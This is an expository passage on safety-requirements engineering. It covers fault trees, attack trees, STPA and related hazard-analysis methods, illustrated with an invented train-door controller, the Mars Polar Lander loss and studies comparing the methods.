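Torrini, Caspi and Raymond (2007), in *From Fault-Trees to Safety Conditions*, prove that a condition derived in this way is the most liberal one for the given tree, so anything stricter would forbid harmless situations. Their project, for the Paris underground operator RATP, concerned interlocking programs, which control signals and track switches so that trains don't collide or derail. Modelling the whole railway and checking the program against it would have been impractical with the tools available. The plan was for railway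 experts to draw fault trees, for an algorithm to extract safety conditions from them, and for a model checker, a tool that explores the states a program can reach, to verify the program against those conditions.

Programmers need something more specific than a plain negation, because the controller can't stop a sensor from breaking. Torrini and colleagues therefore mark each event as controllable or not, and each condition as observable or not. A usable requirement has the form "this command must not occur while these observable conditions hold". On the train, the controller can control the lock release and observe the readings, but it can't observe the actual movement of the wheels. The requirement should therefore be "the controller must not release the lock while either reading is above zero" rather than "while the train is moving".

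Their work also shows which kind of mistake in an OR gate is dangerous. Including an input that would not cause the output makes the safety condition stricter than necessary, while leaving out a cause can let an unsafe program pass. Xiang (2005), in *Fault Tree Analysis and Formal Methods for Requirements Engineering*, concentrates on the first kind and requires a proof that the events below a gate result in the event above it. Ortmeier and Schellhorn, in *Formal fault tree analysis*, call informal reasoning about causes and consequences very error-prone, and use formal reasoning to prove whether a given combination of component failures is critical. Like the completeness proofs in obstacle analysis, such proofs are only as reliable as the facts people supply.

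Ordinary AND gates also do not represent timing. If A reads zero for two seconds on Monday and B does the same on Tuesday, both basic events have occurred but no door has opened. Hansen, Ravn and Stavridou (1998), in *From Safety Analysis to Software Requirements*, address this by giving safety analysts and software developers a shared model of how the system's state changes over time. They write the model in a real-time interval logic, a notation for stating what holds during a period of time. They translate each fault tree into a formula in that logic and derive safety requirements for the software components from it. Hansen had earlier worked out the approach for railway interlocking in *Linking Safety Analysis to Safety Requirements* (1996), which also covers two other kinds of diagram. Gorski and Wardzinski (1996), in *Deriving real-time requirements for software from safety analysis*,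 also started from formalised fault trees.

The train shows what time adds. The bolt takes 500 ms to withdraw, so two false zeros open a door only if they overlap for long enough. The untimed tree asks for sensors that never read zero together on a moving train, which the software can't guarantee. A timed version asks that the controller never keep withdrawing the bolt for 500 ms while the train moves, and there the software can help:

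> If either reading rises above zero while the bolt is withdrawing, the controller shall drive the bolt back within 100 ms.

Two false zeros that overlap for less than 400 ms, for example during a voltage dip, then do no harm. An analyst using only the untimed tree would have had no reason to write this requirement.

Galvao Martins and De Oliveira (2014), in *A case study using a protocol to derive safety functional requirements*, argued that fault tree analysis breaks hazards down well but has no procedure for deriving requirements from the tree. They proposed one, based on a study at a Brazilian maker of electronic medical devices, and tried it on the prototype of a low-cost insulin pump. The case study was meant to help determine whether fault trees give enough guidance to the engineers who write the control software and enough information to those who write the requirements.

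One prototype isn't enough to settle that in general, but the objection is fair. The basic event "sensor A reads zero" doesn't include the 2 km/h threshold, the 200 ms limit or the driver alert. Those details came from the accuracy of the sensors and the speed of the bolt. The tree shows which failures must not coincide, but the engineers still have to work out how the software will detect them and how it should respond.

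### When someone chooses the failures

The 10⁻³ probability of a false zero applies to accidental faults such as broken wires and corroded connectors, not to deliberate forgery. An attacker who wants to open the doors while the train is moving will forge the signals from both A and B, because forging only one is useless. The two false zeros are then completely dependent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a meaningless number. Past frequency is little help either, since there may be no forgeries for ten years and then several in a week because somebody has published instructions.

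In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) keeps the tree structure but puts the attacker's goal at the top and replaces the arithmetic. The simplest version marks each basic step as possible or impossible. A more informative version gives each step a cost. The costs below an AND node add up because the attacker has to complete every step, while below an OR node the attacker can pick the cheapest.

For the doors, suppose that forging the signal from one sensor costs 2,000 euros and tampering with the lock costs 10,000. The cheapest attack is then to forge both signals, which costs 4,000 euros. If A and B use the same protocol and one forgery works on both, the cheapest attack costs 2,000.

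| | Fault tree | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Multiply the probabilities | Add the costs |
| OR | Add the probabilities | Take the cheapest |
| Train doors, sensors independent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per trip | 4,000 euros |
| Train doors, with a shared weakness | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ per trip | 2,000 euros |

The sensors must still be independent, but here that means defeating one must not make it easier to defeat the other. A requirement might be that each sensor signs its readings with its own secret key, so that a key stolen from A can't be used to forge readings from B.

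Because OR works differently in the two trees, the best way to spend money also differs. Making any part in the fault tree more reliable lowers the total at least a little, but in the attack tree it only helps to defend against the cheapest attack. If the railway makes each sensor harder to forge, the cost of the attack rises until it reaches 5,000 euros per sensor. Attacking the lock then costs no more than forging the sensors, so further spending on the sensors is wasted.

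Schneier makes this point with PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but his tree contained much easier ways to read their messages, such as recording what they typed. In his other example, a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to make threats.

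Cost alone doesn't predict who will attack. Schneier stresses that attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks, and that these differences determine which branches matter. Bored graduate students usually won't bribe anyone, while organised criminals may accept the expense and the risk of prison. The railway might decide that it has to withstand a vandal with 1,000 euros but not a foreign army. It can then specify that attacker, just as it specifies the coldest night that the sensors must survive. The figures also need revising, since attacks tend to get cheaper. Someone who has paid 4,000 euros to open the doors of one train may be able to open the next train's doors for almost nothing.

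An attack tree can also be incomplete. Schneier recommends giving it to someone else to extend, possibly over several months, and admits there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. This matters more than forgetting a cause in a fault tree, because the missing attack could be the cheapest one, while a missing cause changes the total only by its own probability, which may be small.

### Choosing the top event, and counting bugs

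Engineers need a top event before they can draw either kind of tree, and they choose it through hazard analysis. Once they have a list of hazards, they can draw a tree for each and compare the trees, which often reveals a conflict. For example, A and B form a two-event cut set in the first tree, but each is a cut set on its own in a tree for "the doors stay locked when passengers have to get out". Any requirement to add another sensor should therefore be checked against both trees.

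Software causes a different difficulty. The tree for the doors omits the controller, which amounts to assuming that its program is perfect. Suppose the program has a counter that overflows after 50 days without a restart, and that the controller then treats every reading as zero. That is a single-event cut set, but it has no failure rate like a wire's, because programs don't wear out. The fault has no effect until the counter overflows, and then it causes a failure on every trip. A second controller running the same program wouldn't help, because two controllers started on the same day would fail on the same day.

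One reply is to assign a probability to the circumstances that trigger the bug instead of to the program. If the depot restarts every train each night, the counter never reaches 50 days, and the chance of failure is the chance that the depot stops restarting them. But this estimate requires knowing about the bug, and it would then be easier to fix it. Xiang mentions fault trees for fault-tolerant software that use such triggering scenarios as their basic events.

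The other reply is to use the tree without numbers. In software fault tree analysis, as Xiang describes it, the analyst starts from a hazardous output and works backwards through the code, either to find a path from some input to that output or to prove that there isn't one. For the door controller, the output would be a command to release the lock while a sensor is sending a speed above zero. The overflowing counter lies on such a path, so the analyst could find it without knowing how often the counter overflows.

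For a program as small as a door controller, the second reply is clearly better. It leads engineers to require a proof that no such path exists, instead of setting a maximum failure rate. For programs too large to analyse this way, they can treat the software as a single event that might occur at any time, and require a separate device to keep the doors shut if it does. On the train, this could be a simple switch, with its own speed sensor and no software, that cuts power to the lock's release motor above 3 km/h.

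## What does hazard analysis start from, and how does it find danger when nothing has failed?

In hazard analysis, engineers start with the losses and list every state of the system that could lead to one. The speed switch that cuts power to the lock's motor guards only against a door opening on a moving train. It doesn't protect passengers who step out onto the viaduct or are stuck in a carriage filling with smoke, and a fault tree for that event gives engineers no reason to consider them.

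*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) applies the method to its own example, an automatic train door. It lists hazards much like the three already given for the invented train and adds a fourth, doors that close on a person.

| | Hazard | Loss | First requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The doors are unlocked while the train is moving | A passenger falls out | The doors must stay locked while the train is moving |
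| H-2 | The doors are unlocked while the train stands with no platform beside them | A passenger falls out | The doors must stay locked while there is no platform beside them |
| H-3 | The doors stay locked when passengers have to get out | A passenger is trapped on board | The doors must unlock when passengers have to get out |
| H-4 | The doors close on a person | A passenger is crushed | The doors must not close on a person |

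Each requirement is the negation of its hazard. The requirements from H-2 and H-3 conflict if a burning train stops where there is no platform.

Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and splitting them later by asking what somebody has to control to prevent each one. For example, an aircraft on the ground stays clear of other objects only if somebody controls its deceleration, acceleration and steering. Splitting the hazard this way gives ten narrower ones. One of them, too little deceleration after landing, leads to a requirement to slow down at a stated rate within a stated number of seconds.

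The choice of losses determines what counts as a hazard. Thomas treats doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop as harmless, because his list of losses doesn't include inconvenience. If the railway added "passengers miss their station" to the list, the same behaviour would be a hazard.

### Functions, driving situations and guide words

Hazard analysis is older than STPA, and different industries use different forms of it. In aviation, engineers do a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway, and ask what would happen if the aircraft could not perform each one, performed it at the wrong moment, or performed it wrongly without the crew noticing. They then classify each failure condition by its worst effect, and the class sets a limit on its probability. On large airliners, a condition that could destroy the aircraft may occur at most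 about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. Each serious condition can then become the top event of a fault tree. The train's target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per trip could have come from an assessment like this.

For cars, ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation and give the pair three scores:

- **Severity**, up to 3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries.
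- **Exposure**, up to 4 for a situation that drivers meet every day.
- **Controllability**, up to 3 if drivers and others could hardly prevent the harm.

The scores determine a level from A to D, which sets how strict the requirement is, including how much evidence engineers need to show they have met it. The standard uses a table, but if no score is zero, adding the scores gives the same result: 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A total below 7 needs only ordinary quality management.

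Suppose a minibus has a powered sliding door. If the door could open at motorway speed, the scores might be 3, 4 and 3, which gives level D. If it could open only at walking pace, they might be 1, 4 and 2, which gives level A. Exposure measures how often the minibus travels at that speed, not how often the door goes wrong. The result is a safety goal with a level attached, such as "the door must not open above 5 km/h, level D".

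The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry in the 1960s. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of the intended design. Applying "more" to the flow in a pipe, for instance, prompts the team to discuss what too much flow would do. The team records each deviation in a table with its causes, effects, safeguards and recommended changes.

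Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) use SHARD, a version for computer-based systems, in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Analysts apply its guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to the flow of information. For the speed reading on the train, "omission" means that no reading arrives, "late" means that a zero reading taken at the platform arrives after the train has left, and "value" means that the reading is zero when the train is moving at 40 km/h. For the request button, "commission" means a request that nobody made.

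In each of these forms, analysts look for departures from what the system is supposed to do. This works less well when the intended behavior is itself wrong. On the viaduct, for example, the train's controller does exactly what its designers intended. A good team might still notice the problem, but none of the guide words leads to it. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe. Their example is an aircraft that flies into the ground under full control, which analysts looking only for technical malfunctions may leave out.

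### Accidents as a problem of control

STPA rests on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe if something enforces the necessary constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when that enforcement is inadequate, which can be because a part is broken or because a working part has the wrong instructions.

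Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an accident involving US Navy aircraft that were transporting missiles. One pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

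In a milder case from Ioana Koglbauer at the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this. Without the cue, pilots braked harder and for longer. The better solution was to add the missing movement, though an engineer who looked only at the pedals would probably have ordered stronger ones.

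Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse parts separately only if the parts behave the same alone as together and feedback does not matter. They accept that these conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but say that software has made them much less so. They describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, so its value depends on what analysts find when they use it.

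### Who controls the doors?

After listing the losses, hazards and first constraints, analysts draw the control structure. This is a diagram of everyone and everything that makes decisions, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. It shows what information people and devices can exchange, and leaves out the wiring. For the invented train, the main contents would be:

| Controller | Commands | What it has to know | Where the information comes from |
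|---|---|---|---|
| Door controller | Open and close the doors | Whether the train is moving, whether there is a platform, whether anyone is in the doorway, whether there is an emergency | Speed sensors A and B, and the request button |
| Driver | Start and stop the train | Whether the doors are shut, whether the sensors agree, whether there is a fire | Speed display and door alert |
| Guard | Reset the check that compares the sensors | Whether anyone has inspected the sensors, whether passengers have to get out | Whatever the guard can see or hear |

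The door controller needs four pieces of information and receives only one. It cannot distinguish a viaduct from a station, so it cannot keep the doors shut on the viaduct. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can sometimes make such flaws obvious before the rest of the analysis begins.

Analysts can also work out the missing feedback by asking what information the controller needs to carry out each responsibility. An aircraft's brake controller that has to release and reapply the brakes in a skid must detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. By the same reasoning, the train's door controller needs a beacon at each platform and a signal for emergencies.

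A controller acts on a model of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. This model is a set of stored values in software or a set of beliefs in a person. It can be wrong even when nothing is broken. For example, if a wheel locks under braking, the controller may treat the train as stopped while it is still moving.

The analysts draw an arrow in the diagram for a command whether or not anyone obeys it. The arrow from the workshop to the guard, "inspect the sensors before resetting the check", belongs there even if guards ignore it, because the analysts must consider what happens when they do.

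The diagram also limits what the analysis can find. Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025), who drew one for partly automated trains in Europe, say that an STPA is only as good as its control structure. For example, an analyst who drew only the train would miss a hazard described in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), which covers a system with both train doors and platform doors. A passenger caught between the two sets of doors might go undetected at departure, even though no component has failed.

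### Four ways for "open doors" to be dangerous

Next, the analysts take each command in turn and ask when it would create a hazard. There are four possibilities. A controller can withhold a command that is needed, give one that is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or hold it for the wrong length of time. For the command "open doors":

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
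|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not open the doors of a stopped train when passengers have to get out | H-3 |
| Withheld | The controller does not reopen doors that have closed on a person | H-4 |
| Given | The controller opens the doors while the train is moving | H-1 |
| Given | The controller opens the doors while the train stands on the viaduct | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The controller opens the doors two seconds before the train has stopped | H-1 |
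| Mistimed | The controller opens the doors five minutes after a fire breaks out | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | The controller stops opening the doors when they are half open, during an evacuation | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | The controller is still holding the doors open when the train pulls away | H-1 |

Each entry lists the controller, the command and the circumstances. The circumstances matter most, because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design. They must describe the real state of the train, not the controller's belief about it. "The controller opens the doors when it wrongly believes that the train has stopped" mixes up the dangerous action with one of its causes, and the action may have other causes.

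Negating an entry gives a requirement on the controller, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train stands with no platform beside it". Neither the worksheet nor the fault tree led to this requirement. To comply with it, the controller must know whether a platform is there, so the platform beacon needs a requirement too.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. This is reasonable, since a controller can hardly do anything with a command except give or withhold it, at some moment and for some length of time. But the table may still be incomplete, because the analysts have to think of the circumstances themselves, and if none of them thinks of viaducts, that row will be missing.

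Thomas reduces this problem by taking the circumstances from the hazards. Movement appears in H-1, a platform in H-2, an emergency in H-3 and a person in the doorway in H-4, so the analyst goes through every combination of those four conditions. This makes it much harder to overlook a combination, but the analysis will still omit any condition that doesn't appear in a hazard.

### Why would a controller do that?

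In the last step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to a causal scenario, an account of how it could come about. The controller may have broken down, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it a bad instruction, or its picture of the situation may be false. The analysts also consider commands that are correct but have no effect. If the controller does not open the doors of a stopped train when passengers have to get out, the scenarios might include:

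- Sensor A is stuck at 5 km/h, so the controller treats the train as moving.
- The controller gives the command, but the fire has burnt through the cable to the lock.
- The design includes no fire signal, so the controller never learns of the emergency.
- The sensors disagreed before the train stopped, and the controller is keeping the doors locked as required.

Analysts could have found the stuck sensor and the burnt cable from the list of parts. The last two scenarios involve no broken part.

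The same questions apply to people. In 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig reported a successful pressure test while oil was already seeping into the well. Thomas says they followed the procedure but did not know that earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key reading invalid. He admits that this simplifies a complicated accident, and a clogged pipe could itself count as a failure. Still, requiring workers to follow the procedure would not have helped, whereas a way to detect the clog, and a procedure that used it, might have.

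He contrasts this with the Texas City explosion in 2005, where operators did break the rules by releasing hydrocarbons into the open air instead of through the proper venting system. Supervisors had encouraged this because it shortened the start-up, and it had worked many times before. The guard who resets the door check without an inspection is in a similar position. Treating either decision as a random error with some probability would hide the reason for it, and therefore the best way to prevent it.

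### Locked in by an emergency stop

Keeping the doors locked after the sensors disagree is a good rule for a moving train, but it can trap passengers once the train stops. If a fire breaks out and the driver brakes hard, the wheel that carries sensor A may lock and slide, so that A reads zero while B reads 60 km/h. After 200 ms, the controller registers a disagreement and keeps every door locked. The train stops and smoke fills the carriage, but the doors stay locked when passengers press the button.

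No part has failed. Sensor A correctly reported that a wheel was not turning, and the controller met its requirement. The fire caused the braking, which caused the lock-in, so passengers are most likely to be locked in when they most need to get out.

Two changes suggested earlier make this worse. Mounting one sensor on an axle without brakes prevents both sensors from reading zero together, but then a locked wheel will nearly always make their readings disagree. Requiring a workshop code for a second reset stops guards from skipping inspections, but it could leave a guard unable to open the doors during a fire.

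The FMEA worksheet recorded the effect of the check as "doors stay locked at the next station", which sounds like a nuisance. The analysts could have added "and the train may be on fire", since the procedure calls for the worst potential consequence. But they were looking at a false sensor reading, so they had little reason to think about evacuation. In STPA, analysts ask when it would be dangerous not to open the doors, which leads them directly to the case of a fire.

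The designers can find a better requirement by asking what the old one protects. It guards against H-1, which can occur only while the train is moving. The doors stay locked after the train stops because the controller no longer trusts its two sensors to show that it has stopped. The designers therefore need evidence of a standstill that does not depend on either sensor, and the separate speed switch can provide it:

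> If someone pulls the emergency handle at a door while the separate speed switch shows less than 3 km/h, that door shall unlock within two seconds, whatever sensors A and B read and whether or not anyone has reset the check. At 3 km/h or more, the door shall stay locked and the handle shall alert the driver.

To test this, a tester makes A and B disagree, stops the test wheel and pulls the handle. The door must unlock. The tester repeats the test with the wheel turning at 10 km/h, and the door must stay locked.

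Because a fire can burn through the cable, another requirement is that the handle must work without electricity. The designers could make the handle pull the bolt back directly and have the switch block the handle at speed with an electromagnet. A power cut would then free the handle even on a moving train. They might accept this, because a passenger would fall only if the power failed and somebody pulled the handle at speed. If the handle needed power to work, a fire that burnt through one cable could trap everyone in the carriage.

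### When two requirements conflict

The new requirement still conflicts with the one from H-2 if the burning train stops on the viaduct. Thomas gives a check that detects such conflicts automatically. For a command in some set of circumstances c, let P(c) mean that giving the command leads to a hazard, N(c) that withholding it leads to a hazard, and R(c) that the controller is required to give it. Safe requirements have to satisfy two conditions:

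- P(c) ⇒ not R(c)
- N(c) ⇒ R(c)

If P(c) and N(c) are both true, no requirement can satisfy both conditions. If a train is burning on the viaduct, opening the doors leads to H-2 and keeping them shut leads to H-3, so the check reports a conflict.

Software can run this check, but people have to resolve any conflicts it finds. Thomas's table shows no conflict here because he marks opening the doors of a stopped train in an emergency as safe wherever the train is. But his hazards include doors opening away from a platform, so by his own definition this is not always safe. He has effectively settled the conflict in favour of evacuation, and most people would probably agree, but the table does not show that he made a choice.

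To settle a conflict openly, analysts trace both requirements back to the losses they are meant to prevent. Locked doors keep passengers from falling, and unlocked doors keep them from being trapped. Both losses can be fatal, so the analysts have to compare how many people are at risk and what else could protect them. If, for example, 80 people are in the carriage, the smoke will kill them within six minutes, and a narrow walkway runs along the viaduct, then one or two people might fall and be seriously hurt if the doors open, but all 80 could die if the doors stay shut.

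The designers therefore separate the two kinds of request. The ordinary button works only beside a platform, and the emergency handle works wherever the train has stopped. They also reduce the remaining danger, for instance by requiring lights above the walkway and a recorded warning when someone pulls the handle. The warning also helps if someone pulls the handle as a prank.

Sometimes the designers can remove the conflict instead. Thomas asks whether the doors should open during a fire while the train is still moving, when either choice could kill someone. He suggests letting passengers walk through to the next carriage so the outer doors can stay shut. The door controller does not control the doors between carriages, so an engineer responsible only for that controller could not have proposed this.

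### Did anything fail on the Mars Polar Lander?

The claim that accidents can happen without a component failure is central to the case for STPA, and the Mars Polar Lander is a good test case. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the software treated a false signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres up, because its requirements did not mention such signals. They conclude that no component failed.

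The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a Special Review Board at NASA's JPL, which was responsible for the mission, explains the mechanism. The software read each leg's sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. In tests, the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, often long enough to produce two readings. The record remained after the signal stopped. At 40 metres, the software checked each sensor, which was healthy by then, and cut the engines based on the old record. No flight data confirm that this happened, so other causes remain possible, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

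One reply to Leveson and Thomas is that a missing requirement is itself a failure. The board's findings give this some support. The system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40, but nobody copied this rule into the software requirements. The software therefore met its own specification but not the system's. If a failure means not doing what is required, whether the software failed depends on which specification it is judged against.

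Leveson and Thomas also differ from the board on why the software was running early. They present this as the programmers' decision, but a system requirement called for the sensor readings to begin early. This fits the broader argument well, since the two requirements were dangerous together once a sentence was missing from one of them.

Leveson and Thomas would probably agree that somebody made a mistake, because they blame the engineering process. More importantly, an analyst working from a list of failures could have caught it. An FMEA of functions could have included a leg sensor that signals touchdown too early, and the Department of Defense's checklist would have prompted analysts to consider it. Leveson and Thomas therefore go too far when they say that methods which examine parts separately cannot identify causes of this kind.

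The designers had considered a faulty sensor. If a sensor signalled touchdown constantly, the software would mark it as bad and ignore it, and a test confirmed that this worked. But they did not test a very similar and dangerous failure, a signal that came and went, and the lander was not protected against it. A more thorough list of failure modes would have included this case.

STPA gives the analyst a more direct route to the cause of the accident. The command "cut the engines" is dangerous while the lander is in the air. One reason for giving it would be a false indication that the lander has touched down, so the analyst asks what could make a leg sensor signal touchdown too early. Answering that question still requires someone who knows how the sensors behave. Engineers had seen the false signals in a test on 16 June 1997, but two weeks later reviewers went through the touchdown code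 without the engineer responsible for the sensors. STPA would have given them a reason to invite that engineer.

Testing could have caught the error too. In 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The error was discovered only when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

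### What an analysis produces, and what it costs

Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD and STPA on a prototype robot that uses two arms to support patients during a breast X-ray. Patients have to hold strenuous positions, and staff cannot support them because of the radiation. The robot's support is useful to people with little upper-body strength but could also endanger them.

The team started with 19 requirements and a diagram of the procedure's eight stages, from switching the robot on to releasing the patient. They applied SHARD to the steps and decisions, and STPA to the actions of patients and radiographers. Besides the dangerous actions at each stage, they identified seven errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading the robot's status or trusting the robot too much. They tightened existing requirements and added seven new ones, for a total of 26.

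One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in less than a second. In the revised version, the robot must first confirm that it has finished starting up, that the patient is ready and that the patient's posture is valid. The time limit applies only after that. A robot that met the original requirement could have moved an arm before the patient was ready. New requirements include a pause for the patient to settle after a change of posture, and another check after any interruption.

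Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings, not from broken parts. This is plausible, but they used STPA only to look for human errors, which made this conclusion more likely. The study also cannot show how often these hazards would have hurt anyone.

Larger systems produce far more requirements. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, studied electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, in a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. They divided operations into five phases, including two for preparation on the ground, and derived 432 requirements. More than half were duplicates, and merging these left 202. They had analysed only the unsafe control actions in the top two of five priority classes, so a full analysis would have produced more. They say STPA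 can produce a few thousand requirements for very complex systems.

The number of cases grows quickly because each new yes-or-no condition doubles it. In the train example, Thomas gives his controller four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Four conditions make 16 combinations, and the controller can give or withhold each command in each one, so analysts have 128 cases to consider before they get to timing. A fifth condition, such as whether the sensors disagree, raises the total to 256. Thomas's procedure can generate the cases automatically, but engineers still have to decide which are dangerous and then work out the causes.

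Leveson and Thomas say that STPA took much less time and money than older methods in comparisons. They developed and teach the method, so their claim needs to be tested in independent experiments. But STPA clearly saves some time in the train example because, as in obstacle analysis, nobody has to examine the silent door chime.

STPA also has no built-in way to prioritize requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they trace back to, which helps if some losses are deaths and others are delays. On the train, almost every requirement traces back to a possible death, so most would tie.

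Chen and colleagues built their own ranking of requirements. Experts score each requirement, with 40% of the weight on the type of measure, 30% on whether existing rules already cover it, and 15% each on time and cost. Removing a cause scores highest, and training or warning signs score lowest. The team multiplies a score derived from these judgements by the priority of the unsafe control action. They vary the inputs by 10% in repeated simulations to test how much small differences in opinion affect the result. Some requirements moved by more than five places between two simulations.

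Varying the scores helps find unstable rankings, but it does not make the ranking objective, as Chen and colleagues suggest. It cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. Multiplying scores that started as ranks also brings back the main problem with the risk priority number. Because cost is part of the score, a cheap requirement can rank above a more important one. The ranking still gives a regulator a better starting point than an unsorted list of 432 items.

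STPA leaves out probabilities, although they would help with ranking. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case and to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard already exists. Thomas also argues that engineers should fix a flawed requirement, as they would a known software bug, instead of estimating its probability. He is right about the missing platform beacon. But a wheel may lock every autumn when leaves make the rails slippery, while a fire may never burn through the lock's cable. If the railway can afford to fix only one of these this year, its engineers need to know how often each happens, which they will have to look for in its braking and fire records.

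## Which method finds more, and how much do they all miss?

A well-chosen example can make a method look good, as the viaduct does for hazard analysis. A fairer test is to have several teams analyze the same system with different methods and compare the dangers they list. Researchers have done this for train doors, car brakes, hospital drugs and military equipment, mostly on a small scale. Nobody has a complete list of the dangers to check against, so most of these experiments can only compare one team's list with another's.

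### Three methods in the classroom

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used a different method for each of three systems: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. For each task, the groups had two hours of training and then two hours to find safety requirements for the software. At the end, the seven members of each group merged their findings into one list.

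| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of all requirements found | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Mean share of all types of requirement found | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Mean time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the first row and the extra time for STPA are statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, though they considered STPA more applicable than FMEA to software.

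STPA took 23% longer than FMEA, but its share was 36% higher, so it also did better per hour of work. STPA had the higher share on all three systems, since its lowest was about 0.40 and FMEA's highest was about 0.36. The published mean, median and standard deviation are enough to calculate these individual results because there are only three per method.

The three mean shares add up to exactly 1. Either no two groups ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a shared requirement once for each group that found it. In that case, if all three groups had found every requirement, each would have scored only 0.33, so the STPA groups' score of 0.44 would not mean that they missed 56% of the requirements.

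The total also includes only the requirements that the groups found. If they wrote lists of 44, 33 and 23 requirements, the shares would be 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23 whether the system needed 100 requirements or 1,000. The experiment therefore shows which method produced the longest lists, but it can't measure the requirements that every group missed.

A longer list may also contain more padding, such as the duplicates that made up over half of the STPA requirements for electric aircraft. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner partly deal with this by also counting types of requirement, such as those about a missing input or a wrong output. STPA still leads FMEA on that measure, but by less (0.70 against 0.63). The types come from a NASA guidebook and Leveson's own book, so the measure may favour STPA, which directs analysts to some of the same types.

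The sample is only nine lists, because seven students who agree on one list count as one result. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and engineers who have used FMEA for 20 years might do better with it than with a method they learned that morning. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA in a two-hour session, but weak evidence about professionals.

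Other researchers have compared what the methods can do instead of counting their results. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from a system's functions. They tried both on a system that protects subsea oil and gas equipment and concluded that STPA was the better choice, citing, among other reasons, how much of the system each method could model and how well it handled interactions between parts. These are sensible reasons to expect better results, but they do not show how many real dangers each method would catch. In a later doctoral thesis, Zikrullah (2022) described STPA as inefficient because it produced unnecessary requirements, which is another reason to distrust simple counts.

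Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency brakes and judged them by whether people would accept and use them. That matters to a company choosing a method, but engineers can accept a method that misses many hazards.

### Does STPA find everything that the older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that, in all of the many comparisons, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, and many others. They also report that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only those using STPA found its cause. For details, they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops.

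In a comparison that Leveson co-wrote, analysts applied STPA to the warning system of a military helicopter. They found all the causes that an independent analysis by traditional methods had found, and more. Sulaman and colleagues mention other comparisons, including one on an air traffic procedure in which STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. They also point out that the earlier comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA came from people who had helped to develop STPA.

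Their own study had no such link. One researcher analysed a car's collision avoidance system with STPA. A colleague who had not seen the results then applied FMEA, using the same documents. The two analyses took about the same time. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21.

The published counts of the overlap differ slightly. A diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, nine by STPA only and eight by FMEA only. The table behind it matches 13 FMEA entries to 11 STPA entries, because two of the STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found. Both counts give 30 different hazards, including eight that only FMEA found. Those eight include a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. The hazards that only STPA found include three cases of the car braking for no reason.

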